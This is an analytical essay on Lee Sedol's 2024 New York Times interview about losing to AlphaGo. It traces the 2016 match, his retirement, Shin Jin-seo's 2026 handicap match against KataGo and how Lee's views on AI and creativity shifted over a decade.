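# Lee Sedol's 2024 New York Times interview on losing to AI and the changed meaning of Go

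## The 2016 match, Lee's retirement and how humans now fare against Go programs

Lee Sedol is a retired South Korean professional player of the board game Go. In March 2016 he played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, and lost four. He stopped playing professionally in November 2019. In a July 2024 interview about the defeat, he told The New York Times that much of people's old awe for creativity and originality had vanished since AI appeared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. Much of what he says about AI rests on the simpler, checkable belief that no person can beat Go programs any more.

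### Go and AlphaGo

Go (baduk in Korean) began in China some 3,000 years ago, according to an AFP report at Courthouse News, and most of its players still live in China, Japan and South Korea. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group removes that group from the board. Whoever holds more territory at the end wins. Black goes first, so in an even game White gets a few points in compensation, usually including a half point to prevent ties, which is why games are won by margins like 4.5 or 11.5. A clearly weaker player takes Black and starts with handicap stones already on the board.

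Computers reached the top in chess long before they did in Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, largely by searching through enormous numbers of continuations and scoring the positions at the end of each. This method worked badly in Go. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a search that tries everything becomes unmanageable within a few turns. Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Go positions are also harder to score. A chess program can estimate roughly who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but a Go stone in a half-empty corner may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on fights that have not happened yet. Strong players judged this by feel, and nobody had managed to write a formula for it. Before AlphaGo, many experts thought a program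 that could beat a top professional was still about a decade away.

AlphaGo used two neural networks in place of the missing formula. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on about 30 million moves by strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move a little more than half the time. This network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind then had versions of it play each other and adjusted it towards the moves that won. The games from that self-play were used to train the second, the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. At each step, it followed the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the policy network's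 probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. So the search began with the moves a strong human would consider, and turned to others only when those moves gave poor results. The value network, along with fast simulated play to the end of the game, scored the positions the search reached. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had visited most.

### The match in Seoul

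Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo. He had started playing Go at five and turned professional at 12. He held the highest rank, 9-dan, and had topped the world ranking in the late 2000s. Fortune (2016) credited him with 18 international titles. He expected to win the match in a "landslide", according to The Verge's report on his retirement.

AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth and lost the fifth. All five games were played between 9 and 15 March and ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and Lee received $150,000 for taking part and $20,000 for the game he won. DeepMind gave the million-dollar winner's prize to charities and Go organisations. The Korea Baduk Association, which oversees the professional game in South Korea, awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan. Lee apologised to the South Korean public, saying "I failed."

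Two moves from the match became famous. The first was AlphaGo's 37th in game two, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in that situation. Experts watching took it for a mistake at first, and The Verge calls it decisive. DeepMind said afterwards that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. In the terms above, P was tiny, but AlphaGo chose the move because the search gave it a high Q. It is fair to call the move original, because the program had learned from human games and still chose a move it rated as very unlikely for a human.

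The other was Lee's 78th move in game four, a wedge into the middle of AlphaGo's position which admirers call the "hand of God". DeepMind gave the same figure for it, about one in 10,000. This time the low probability hurt AlphaGo, because its search spends little time on moves with a tiny P, so it had probably examined very few of the lines that followed. It replied badly, and its estimate of its winning chances did not collapse until several moves later.

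Lee was jubilant that day and said he would not trade the win for anything in the world. But in 2019 he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that he had probably won because of a bug (CNN, 2019). He said he had played a move that could not be "countered straightforwardly", and the program had responded strangely. "Bug" may be the wrong word for a network misjudging a rare position, but Lee was right that the program had gone wrong and had not simply been outplayed over a whole game.

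People often call Lee the only human ever to beat AlphaGo. The Verge limits that claim to tournament play, because the professional Fan Hui had won two time-capped games against the program during its development. No one played another significant match against the version Lee faced. In 2017 the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 to a stronger AlphaGo. That same year DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, without using any human games. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

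### Retirement and a last match

Lee resigned from the Korea Baduk Association in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career. The explanation reported around the world came from the Yonhap interview, in which he said that even if he became the top player, there would still be AI, "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Lee had other reasons for retiring besides AI, some of which he gave earlier. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* reports that in March 2019 he lost a special match to Ke Jie and said that year might be his last. Asked why, he cited Ke, saying that it was going to get harder to beat these young players and that he felt exhausted. Futurism's *Even if I become the number one* adds two grievances that he also mentioned to Yonhap. He had already left the Korean professional league in a dispute over how it handled money, and his nationality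 kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. Accounts that attribute his retirement only to AI leave out these reasons, though he could still have meant what he said about AI.

Lee marked his retirement with three games in December 2019 against HanDol, a South Korean program that had already beaten the country's top five players. Before the first game, he told Yonhap that he felt he would lose even with two handicap stones, but he won. He then lost the second game, which was played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again had two stones. Neither Lee nor anyone else took his win as contradicting his statement that AI is an entity that cannot be defeated, because he had won with a handicap.

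### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean 9-dan and the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul. KataGo is an open-source program that builds on the research behind AlphaGo, and many professionals train with it.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game against KataGo on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. An unexpected early move had caught him off guard. On 19 July he won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves and about four hours and 50 minutes; 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called him the first professional to win an official game against KataGo at its strongest, though with a two-stone handicap. On 21 July he won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선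 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The prize was 250 million won and a Genesis car.

Shin had two handicap stones in every game. In the decider, they gave him an 18.5-point lead at the start and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Such estimates assume that both sides play at the program's level, so Shin could still lose from that position, as he had in the first game. He had five hours, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The organisers also made KataGo stop computing during Shin's turns, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains. At 20 seconds each, KataGo's roughly 145 moves in game two add up to less than 50 minutes, which left about four hours for Shin.

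If Shin's head start was worth 18.5 points, KataGo made up 14 of them in game two, which he won by 4.5, and seven in game three. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) puts the starting lead nearer 17 points, which would lower both figures slightly. Either way, the world's best player lost ground in both of the games he won, and won only because his head start was large enough. Some of this was deliberate, since a player who is well ahead does well to give up a few points for safety, so the figures somewhat overstate the gap in skill. Even allowing for that, the gap is far too large for an even match to look winnable.

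His tactics fit that reading. In game two he chose a long, intricate corner sequence called the "flying dagger", which fills a large part of the board early and leaves less open space for a comeback. It worked until the middle game, when KataGo counterattacked and, as he said afterwards, he thought for a while that he was going to lose. Before game three he said he would avoid fights and hold territory, and he mostly did, apart from one attack that began at move 80 and secured the centre for him. According to 羊城晚报, humans end up playing this way because when a strong program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, they can be almost sure it has a good continuation, and that belief alone changes what they dare to try.

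The result is still significant. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites two South Korean news outlets. Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had been crushing professionals at two stones before this, and Yonhap said that people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose the match and would have counted a single win as a success. Shin himself had hoped for three wins, but after the first game he thought that even one would be hard. Yonhap took the comeback as proof that humans can still contend with the best programs and improve. That holds at two stones, but in the even matches Lee lost 4–1 and Ke lost 3–0. Shin's result is weak evidence against what Lee said in 2019, because Lee was talking about being number one, and a number one who needs a head start is in the position he described.

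Much of the East Asian coverage mentioned the handicap prominently. The headline of 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026), on the first game, describes a wall that Shin could not get over even with two stones placed first, and 观察者网 began its headline on the last game with the two stones. The handicap was less prominent in coverage from further away. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, from September 2026, doesn't mention it in the headline, and its opening sentence describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, on 21 July. A reader would naturally assume an even match, a sort of reversal of 2016. The sentence is also wrong, because Shin's first win came two days earlier and he was not the first person to beat KataGo.

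An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had done that in 2023, and without a head start. Researchers have shown that even Go programs far stronger than any human have blind spots that an opponent can learn to exploit. A program from FAR AI, a research organisation in California, had found this weakness over more than a million games, and Pelrine learned the method from it. Roughly, the player lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring while distracting the program elsewhere on the board. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Pelrine said that an intermediate amateur could learn to do it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence, including further training against such attacks. Some stopped the existing attacks, but none withstood newly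 trained attackers. It is less clear whether a person could still use the method to beat the version that Shin faced, since KataGo's developers have added such positions to its training.

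## What Lee said in the interview, and in what setting

The New York Times published its article about Lee on 10 July 2024, under a headline that began "Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns". Its reporters, Daisuke Wakabayashi and Jin Yu Young, call their interview with him recent but give no date. A photographer took his picture for the article on 27 May, in one of his Go academies in Hanam, near Seoul. The reporters also quote his older brother Lee Sang Hoon, who still plays professionally; the former professional Lee Hajin; and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who sent a written statement.

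Newspapers in other countries reprinted the article, and some shortened it. *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, in Malaysia's The Star, has the fullest text. *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (Wakabayashi and Young, 2024), in Puerto Rico's San Juan Daily Star, ends with Lee's retirement after he stopped enjoying Go. It omits that he went on to found an academy for children with about a dozen branches, write several books and design board games inspired by Go.

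### What he told the reporters

Lee received the proposal for the 2016 match through Lee Hajin, who was working at the International Go Federation. He accepted without much thought because he figured it would be "fun", by which he meant fun "with the presumption that I was going to win". He had said much the same at a news conference during the match. He also told the reporters that he had expected AI to beat humans someday and "just didn't think it was here yet". By his own account, then, he was wrong about when it would happen rather than whether it could, and he now wants other people to avoid that mistake.

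During the match, a DeepMind engineer sat across the board from Lee and placed the stones where AlphaGo indicated, while more than 200 million people watched. Lee found it disconcerting to have no real human opponent. AlphaGo played in a style he had never seen. He was used to working out what the person opposite him was thinking and feeling, which was now pointless. "I couldn't get used to it," he said. This complaint is separate from his complaint about losing.

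Wakabayashi and Young then quote the line that most people remember, that losing to AI, "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing". Retellings often drop the "in a sense". This is the only line that Wakabayashi and Young explicitly place in the interview. They give no setting for most of Lee's other remarks, which presumably come from the same conversation.

About his retirement he said, "I could no longer enjoy the game. So I retired." But he retired more than three and a half years after losing to AlphaGo, and the reporters mention none of his other reasons, such as the dispute with the Korean league. His account may well still be sincere, since people looking back over eight years tend to remember the reason that came to matter most to them.

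Just before that quotation, the reporters write that Lee had seen Go as an art form, an extension of a player's own personality and style, and that it was now cast aside for an algorithm's ruthless efficiency. They don't put any of this in quotation marks, and Asia Business Daily was careful to attribute the passage to the newspaper. The reporters didn't invent the idea of Go as an art, though. In the publisher's description of Jang (2025), *The future came first*, a book by the South Korean writer Jang Kang-myeong, Lee explains his retirement by saying that he had learned Go as something like an art, and that this art had collapsed. "Ruthless efficiency" and "cast aside" are the reporters' own words. "Cast aside" also implies that other players gave up style for efficiency, but the reporters never quote Lee as saying so.

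His broadest claim is that people used to be "in awe of creativity, originality and innovation" and that since AI came "a lot of that has disappeared". "That" could mean the awe or the qualities themselves. The reporters take it to mean the awe, because they introduce the quotation as a worry that AI may change what humans value, though Lee says the change has already happened. Asia Business Daily opens its report with the other reading, that creativity and other things people once revered have disappeared. Testing the first reading would require finding out what people admire now and what they admired before 2016. If originality itself has faded, there should be less of it in what people make, including the moves they play.

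Lee Sedol gives no evidence for either claim, and he was in an unusual position to judge. Lee Hajin told the reporters that he had been an idol whom everyone looked up to. A champion who loses in public and later retires will probably see some admiration for himself fade, whether or not people in general admire creativity less. Lee Sedol may still be right, but this is a reason to treat the remark as one man's impression.

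The article ends with Lee's daughter, who was 17 and in her last year of high school. Lee said that when they discuss what she should study at university, they often talk about choosing a job that AI won't easily replace or will affect less. He thinks it is "only a matter of time before AI is present everywhere".

### Whether he said he had lost his purpose

The reporters don't quote Lee saying that he lost his purpose, or anything equivalent. That is a natural reading, but it is inferred from his collapsing world, his lost enjoyment, the reporters' passage about art, and their remark that he worries about what humans value. Other journalists have drawn a similar conclusion. In *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, published in South Korea's Financial News, 연 (2026) wrote that AI changed what it meant to be a professional Go player and that this weighed heavily in Lee's decision to retire,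 though this is also the reporter's statement and not a quotation from Lee.

The inference is reasonable but goes a little further than the quotations. Lee clearly says he lost the pleasure of playing, but a person can stop enjoying an activity and still think it worth doing, and his life after 2019 looks partly like that. He opened a dozen schools to teach Go to children, which someone who believed the game had become pointless would be unlikely to do, though the academies are also a business and teaching beginners is not much like competing at the top. It is safer to say that Lee lost his reason for playing Go professionally but kept other reasons for staying involved in the game.

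### The talk at the education fair

Lee made two of the article's gloomiest remarks, "I faced the issues of AI early, but it will happen for others" and "It may not be a happy ending", to a crowd of students and parents at a community education fair in Seoul, not in the interview. Wakabayashi and Young give this setting in the text, but the newspaper also put the second remark in the subheading without it. The Indian newspaper DT Next kept the original subheading in its shortened copy, Wakabayashi and Young, *Defeated by A.I., a legend in the board game go warns*, where the remark follows a sentence that describes Lee's loss as the harbinger of "a new, unsettling era".

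The reporters don't name the fair, but it was probably the Y Education Expo, which the Seoul district of Yangcheon-gu held from 16 to 18 May 2024, eleven days before the photograph at the academy. Lee lectured there on the first day, straight after an opening ceremony attended by about 500 people, including students and parents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Encounter with Future Advanced Classrooms* (2024). The city, audience and timing all fit. However, Lee lectures on AI regularly, and the remarks the Korean press quoted from the expo differ from those in the American article.

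If it was the same talk, the setting was more cheerful than the quotation suggests. The Asia Business Daily's *Yangcheon-gu's Another Classroom Outside the Classroom 'Y Education Expo' Draws 53,000 Visitors* (2024) reports that one of the advertised topics was "Human Creativity and Intuition Surpassing Artificial Intelligence". Earlier in the programme, a robot had performed with a human violinist and the mayor had chatted on stage with a humanoid robot. Lee told the audience that he had faced AlphaGo when he knew very little about AI, and that young people should understand the changes coming and prepare for them thoroughly. Many of the parents at the expo had come for advice on university admissions, and to them "it may not be a happy ending" would have sounded like a reason to prepare. The line was also presumably translated from Korean, so its wording is weak evidence of exactly how pessimistic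 Lee was.

The rest of the headline, "Get Ready for What's Next", is a fair summary of that advice. The reporters write that Lee is not a doomsayer. In their paraphrase, he thinks that AI may replace some jobs and create others, and that it is important to remember that humans both invented Go and designed the program that mastered it.

That last point is a common consolation, though it works better for some people than for others. It makes AlphaGo's win a human achievement, but one that belongs to the engineers at DeepMind and, more distantly, to whoever invented Go. The players get credit only for the recorded games AlphaGo first learned from. Someone who admired Lee for his originality could admire the engineers for theirs instead, so people might feel as much awe overall as before, but Lee would still have lost his share of it.

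### How others retold it

News sites that summarised the interview tended to make it darker. The technology site The Decoder did this mainly by using stronger verbs. The original article says Lee "had a hard time accepting the defeat", while The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* says he was unable to accept it and resigned, and that an algorithm's efficiency "shattered" his personality as expressed in Go. The original says Lee and his daughter often talk about jobs, but The Decoder says he advises her to study a field that AI can't easily replace. The Decoder also says he believes himself "eternally second-best", a phrase with no counterpart in the original. It may paraphrase what he said in 2019 about being number one, but a reader would think he said it in 2024. However, The Decoder does place the education-fair remarks at the fair, include his point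 about new jobs, and note that his claim about human values seems anecdotal.

NextShark's *Go legend defeated by AI warns of the tech’s harmful impacts* changed the meaning more, while using almost entirely Lee's own words. NextShark, an American site covering Asian news, joined the two sentences from the fair to the two about awe and creativity and presented all four as one statement to The New York Times. The possible unhappy ending then leads straight into the lost awe, as though Lee had said that the unhappy ending would be a world that no longer admires creativity. He may believe that, but in the Times article he never says what the unhappy ending would be, and the parents at the fair could as easily have thought of their children's jobs.

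### From one player to other people

Lee's warning depends on the word "early". If he met the problems of AI early, then other people will meet them later, and his experience is a kind of forecast. The publisher of the book *Before, After, and Beyond AlphaGo* makes the same inference cheerfully, calling Go players "pioneers in human–AI coexistence" with lessons for everyone else. Jang, who interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six other experts on Go, is gloomier about it. He thinks that what has happened in Go since 2016 will happen in many industries.

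For this to be right, AI has to become better than the best people at other kinds of work, and the people doing that work have to know it. Both were easy in Go. Every game has a winner, so five games were enough to convince Lee and nearly everyone watching. Teaching and law have no such clear results, so a teacher or a lawyer could go on believing for years, perhaps correctly, that the machine is worse. But the condition is easier to meet than it used to be. In 2025, the description of Jang's book still referred to machines creatively solving difficult mathematical problems "someday", and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics.

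Other people would also have to value in their work what Lee valued in his. No program took his job. Professional tournaments are for humans, and he could have kept playing in them, as his brother has. His brother also found the result shocking, but he now trains with AI and says that professionals are trying to close the gap, though they are "a long way away". What Lee lost depended on being the best, or at least on the best player being a person. Most people have always known that thousands of others do their work better, and they get their satisfaction from being useful, from their colleagues and from the pay. A nurse whose patient recovers has not obviously lost anything because a program makes better diagnoses.

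Jang has a good reply to this. He argues that ordinary Go professionals lost something too, even though they kept their jobs. Fans now want commentators to explain the AI's recommended moves more than to give their own opinions, and players who improve quickly come under suspicion of cheating with a program. He also doubts that a person can escape by declining to use AI, because other people's use of it changes what everyone in the profession pursues. Lee says that AI will create new jobs, but Jang asks whether these will be sources of pride or just of income. Jang also found players whose experience differed from Lee's, who welcomed AI because it helped them make up for a late start or a lack of contact with the top players.

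The hardest condition to check is that AI's superiority caused the collapse, rather than the way Lee found out about it. He expected to win and lost the match within four days, in front of an enormous audience. If the shock caused most of the harm, his advice to learn about the technology now is good, and people who follow it should suffer less than he did. His experience would then be a poor guide to theirs, since they will have had years of warning. If the harm came from knowing that a better player exists and always will, his experience is a more worrying sign for others and his advice is less useful, because people who see this coming will still be surpassed. His lectures fit the first explanation, and his statement "I could no longer enjoy the game" fits the second. Both are probably partly true.

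Chess gives some reason to doubt that superiority is enough by itself. The Decoder contrasts Lee with Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, who also stand no chance against the best programs and seem much less troubled by it. Kasparov has said that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players. (He was a good deal angrier in 1997, when he lost to Deep Blue, so part of the difference may simply be time.)

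Lee's conversations with his daughter are about another danger, losing a job to AI or never getting one. His own history is of little help to her here, because AI took away his enjoyment of Go but not his place in the profession. He also has no more experience than other parents in predicting which jobs will last.

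## What Lee said before and after

Lee Sedol has talked about AI in public for ten years. He usually speaks Korean, so most of the English quotations are translations, and slight differences in tone between them may mean nothing. He has called AlphaGo creative since he played it, and since at least 2020 he has said that AI made him doubt the worth of what he had spent his life on. His view of what is left for people to do has changed more.

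### From the match to 2020

Before game two of the 2016 match, Lee thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities. Its move 37 in that game changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes the remark without a date, and it also appears in a 2017 documentary about the match.

This was a larger concession than it may seem. The day before the first game, he had said that a computer "does not play by understanding the beauty of Go" and that his own job was to play more beautifully (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Go master*, Associated Press). He could hold both views, because a program might find a beautiful move without understanding beauty. But a program that can do this is a rival to a player whose job is to play beautifully. He also predicted that day that the match could feel like playing alone, which was his complaint in 2024.

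Lee Sedol took the defeat calmly, at least in public. After the last game he said he didn't necessarily think AlphaGo was superior to him, that the result showed his own weaknesses and not humanity's, and that he had enjoyed all five games, according to Youkyung Lee's *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat* (2016). Eight years later he described the same loss as his world collapsing. Some of his calm in 2016 was probably good manners, but his view was also reasonable then, since he had just won one game and kept another close. He seems to have lost hope later. In a 2026 lecture he said that the AlphaGo version called Master amazed him in 2017, but that when AlphaGo Zero followed about six months later he could no longer even be amazed, because he couldn't understand what its moves were for. If he remembers this correctly, the shock of losing in Seoul affected him less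 than seeing the programs improve beyond his reach.

Lee's explanation in The New York Times in 2024, including the passage about art, matches what he had been saying since at least June 2020, seven months after he retired. That month he said on a talk show on the South Korean channel tvN that AlphaGo had influenced his decision to retire. He had learned Go as a form of scholarship and art, and AI made him question whether it was really that valuable, Asia Business Daily reported. He said he would learn the game again but not turn professional. He also spoke wistfully about how easily players now learn from other people's games online. The internet brought that change, so he would have had reason to miss the old way of learning even without AlphaGo.

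### Two statements at Google in March 2024

On 19 March 2024, less than four months before the article, Lee visited Google Korea for its 20th anniversary. Google published a post under his name, and Google Korea interviewed him. The post and the interview differ a good deal in mood.

In the post *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that Go "became even more popular in Korea" after the match and that students can learn far more by studying AI's games. He gave no figures, and a burst of interest after such a famous match is easier to believe than lasting growth. He also wrote that AlphaGo had to be creative, "not just calculative", and that he was "quite optimistic" about AI in daily life, as long as people set clear principles and standards for it.

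In the interview, Lee said that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm of a human game and that playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall. He said it played so well that he felt alienated. According to The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he described the Go he had learned as an art in which two people think alone and then meet to create a single masterpiece. Learning with AI now felt "like looking at an answer sheet", which he said had good sides and many regrettable ones. Of AI in general, he said "the most important thing is speed control". Asked whether he would take up Go again in another life, he said he would learn it but was no longer sure about turning professional. He added with a smile that building AI might be fine too.

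These statements are consistent. In both, Lee calls for principles and standards and says that AI helps people learn. But the post leaves out what he disliked about learning that way. Someone who had read only the post would have thought from the July article that Lee had changed his mind, but he had told Google much the same thing in the spring.

### From the article to the anniversary

Lee did shift on AI policy. On 26 September 2024, eleven weeks after the article, he spoke at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan. He again called Go an art that two players make together, but he also warned that excessive fear and regulation were holding technology back. He said that South Korea, a latecomer to AI, could lead if it relaxed burdensome rules, according to UNIST's *Lee Se-dol's AlphaGo Match Reminiscences*. Wanting clear standards is compatible with wanting fewer rules, but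 his emphasis had moved from controlling the speed of AI in March to the danger of falling behind in September. UNIST's English text is rough, so it is unclear exactly how strong his warning was.

The university later made him a professor, and he began teaching a course on board game design for scientists. At a press conference there in April 2025, he said that the times need people who can create games like Go, "rather than just being good at playing Go", according to UNIST. Inventing games is a real answer to being outplayed, because the inventor doesn't have to be the best player. But far fewer people can invent games than can play them, and AI could become better at inventing them too.

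After his appointment he also held a recorded conversation with Honglak Lee, chief scientist of LG AI Research, the South Korean electronics group's AI laboratory. Lee Sedol said it was frightening that the meaning of something he had given 30 years to could "be lost in an instant", and he said the same would probably happen in every industry. He didn't regret retiring. He hoped that working with AI would raise human thinking until people watching a game of Go ask whether a human is really playing, according to LG AI Research's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*.

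### The anniversary year

On 9 March 2026, Lee returned to the hotel where he had played AlphaGo, for Enhans, a start-up that develops AI agents. He asked its agent to write a Go program, which took about 20 minutes. After playing a few moves against the program, he said that it felt stronger than AlphaGo and that a human probably couldn't beat it. A few moves can't establish that, although programs that strong have been free to download for years. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Kim also reports Lee saying that since retiring he had lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap, and had barely won when the program had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time. Lee said he had never played AI on even terms in those years, but he overlooked the second HanDol game unless he meant only private games.

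In April, Lee and Demis Hassabis spoke at a Google event in Seoul marking the anniversary. Lee called the match "an incredible stroke of luck that became a turning point in my life". He said he had taken pride in playing creative Go, and that AlphaGo made him realise how limited his perspective was, Asia Business Daily reported. Hassabis, who gave him a plaque, called move 37 the "most incredible moment" of the match because it showed that AI could be creative, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). Lee's descriptions of the match as a stroke of luck and as the collapse of his world can both be true, since it helped to end his career and also made him known to people who have never played Go.

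Lee gave his fullest account of what remains for humans on 16 July, at a forum for chief executives on Jeju Island, the day before Shin Jin-seo lost his first game to KataGo. Jo's *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (2026) quotes him as saying that conviction, philosophy and narrative "are things only humans have". He did not include creativity, and at the same forum he said that AI sometimes produces "remarkably creative ideas" in Go and many other fields because it lacks human preconceptions, according to The Korea Times' *AI's future hinges on smarter users, better chips, new business models* (2026).

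In 2016 Lee thought the difference between people and machines lay in the beauty of Go, which shows up in the moves. By 2026 he thought it lay in having aims and a story of one's own. A stronger program can't refute the newer claim by playing better, so the claim is safer, but it is also less useful to a player deciding on a move. He also told the executives to drop their fixed ideas while keeping their convictions. 서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) reports that he thinks humans set direction and philosophy, while AI is overwhelming within limited areas. On that reading, a conviction concerns where to go and a fixed idea concerns how to get there. Lee's own case is hard to fit into this distinction, because his belief that Go is an art without right answers, which AI shook, could be either.

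Lee said he had expected AI programs to raise everyone's level and end the era of the dominant champion. Instead, he said, lower-ranked professionals now almost never beat the top ones, because the top players understand AI better. He expects a similar divide in society between people who only ask AI questions and people who use it as an agent, as wide as the one between the illiterate and the literate. Go is weak evidence for this prediction because a slightly better player takes the whole win, so a small advantage in using AI counts for a lot. In much other work, it is enough to do the job well, and a tool that lifts weak workers to that level narrows the gap that matters.

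### The answer sheet and the loss of meaning

In an interview with 연 of the Financial News on 31 August 2026, Lee gave his clearest explanation of what he thinks he lost. He said, in translation, that he had learned Go as an art, that art has no right answers and shouldn't have any, and that with AI, players "in effect came to study while looking at the answer sheet". He had expected to advance the technique of Go, or to show a path in some larger sense, and to inspire others by doing so. "When AI came, that didn't work out." In his view, players who have to understand and follow AI can't show anyone the way, so the meaning was lost.

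The first part of this argument is open to a mathematical objection. Go is a finite game in which both players see everything. As long as the rules forbid endless repetition, every position has a best result that the player to move can force, and any move that keeps this result is a right answer. Go therefore had right answers before AI, which only made good guesses at them available. AI analysis is also not a true answer sheet, because it estimates the chance of winning and can be badly wrong, as Kellin Pelrine showed in 2023. It often rates several moves as nearly equal, which leaves a player room for taste, and it doesn't explain the moves it gives.

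Lee's complaint still holds despite most of this if it is about authority. When nobody could settle whether a move was good, a champion's opinion carried weight, and his new ideas could change how others played for years. Now that anyone with a computer can check a move, the champion has to check too. This loss of authority mainly affects the few people who could hope to lead the game, while club players may benefit from being able to check their moves.

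In the interview, Lee says that meaning was lost, and the newspaper adds in brackets that he meant as a professional Go player. This fits the narrower reading that he lost only his reason for competing, not his purpose in general. He also laughed and called himself, "in a way", the first person to lose his job in the age of AI, but he had resigned, so the remark is better read as a joke.

Lee also said in the interview that the Go world met AI five years before other fields did. The figure is rough, but reasonable if he was thinking of the chatbots and image generators that reached the public in the early 2020s. Asked whether he would play AlphaGo again if he could return to 2016, he said "of course". He considers it a great honour to have been the first to face it, and regrets only that he knew so little about AI and prepared too little. He thinks more preparation might have changed a lot.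 These remarks suggest that he does not regret the match itself, and they fit the advice he gave parents in 2024.

### A human kind of Go again

Nine days later, on 9 September, he spoke more hopefully about the game at the AI World conference in Seoul, where he appeared with Kim Deok-jin, who heads an institute for IT communication. He said the gap in skill between himself and Shin was like that between heaven and earth, and that he would now need handicap stones against him. He attributed this to the enormous progress of AI. He said a player who understands even three of every ten moves that AI suggests can be a top player. He also said that after years of studying AI, players understood the game much better and had "begun again to play a Go that is only human" (in translation). The Financial News reporter paraphrases him as adding that new patterns from AI are becoming the basis of original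 games.

Whether he was taking back his 2024 remark depends on what he meant by it. If it was about people's awe, the September statement doesn't contradict it, because professionals could be playing more original Go than ever while spectators, who see a program's evaluation of each move, are less impressed. If it was about originality itself, he has revised the claim, at least for Go, and what he described in 2024 looks like a phase. The word "again" implies such a phase, in which players mostly copied the programs before they understood them. Game records can show whether that happened.

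The first reading seems likelier, mainly because Lee hadn't become more cheerful about his own loss. In August he described it in stronger terms than he had in 2024. The human Go he spoke of in September also comes after years of learning from AI, so its players still aren't leading the way as he had hoped to. The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo* reported that he told students in May that a creative move comes from "countless failures and persistent effort", but he was describing how people create, not whether anyone is in awe of the result. He is also judging as an outsider, since by his own account the best players are now far above him, though he can still read their games better than almost anyone.

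### How much the hosts mattered

Lee made many of his hopeful statements at events run by organisations with an interest in AI, and some closely matched the host's purpose. Enhans held its event, sponsored by Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, to demonstrate the commercial potential of AI agents. Days beforehand, the company was already presenting it as a collaboration rather than a showdown, according to The Korea Times' *10 years after AlphaGo, Lee Sedol meets AI again*. On the day, Lee announced "an era of collaboration". His May talk launched a school at UNIST, his employer, where students will plan their studies around their own research questions, as UNIST's *Beyond the Answer* explains. Lee told them they needed their own questions. On Jeju, he praised conviction to executives gathered by the Federation of Korean Industries for a lecture about leaders.

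Lee's hosts seem to have influenced what he emphasised and how he ended his remarks, but much less what he said had happened to him. He made gloomy remarks even to people with AI to sell. The tennis wall remark and the call to control AI's speed come from an interview with Google Korea, and he told a company that builds AI models that 30 years of meaning had been lost in an instant. The Financial News, which organised AI World with the science ministry, ran the August interview as a preview and told readers in the headline not to panic, yet the interview contains his most detailed account of the loss. His optimism at product events therefore deserves more scepticism than his account of losing his reason to compete, which he gave on an entertainment show in 2020 and has since repeated to very different audiences.

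In October 2026 the broadcaster KBS began a five-part reality series called "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which Lee Sedol tries work that AI can't yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, 2026). Lee Sedol said the show's title alone had won him over. He also said he was still looking for something to replace Go, according to The Korea Daily's *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards* (2026).

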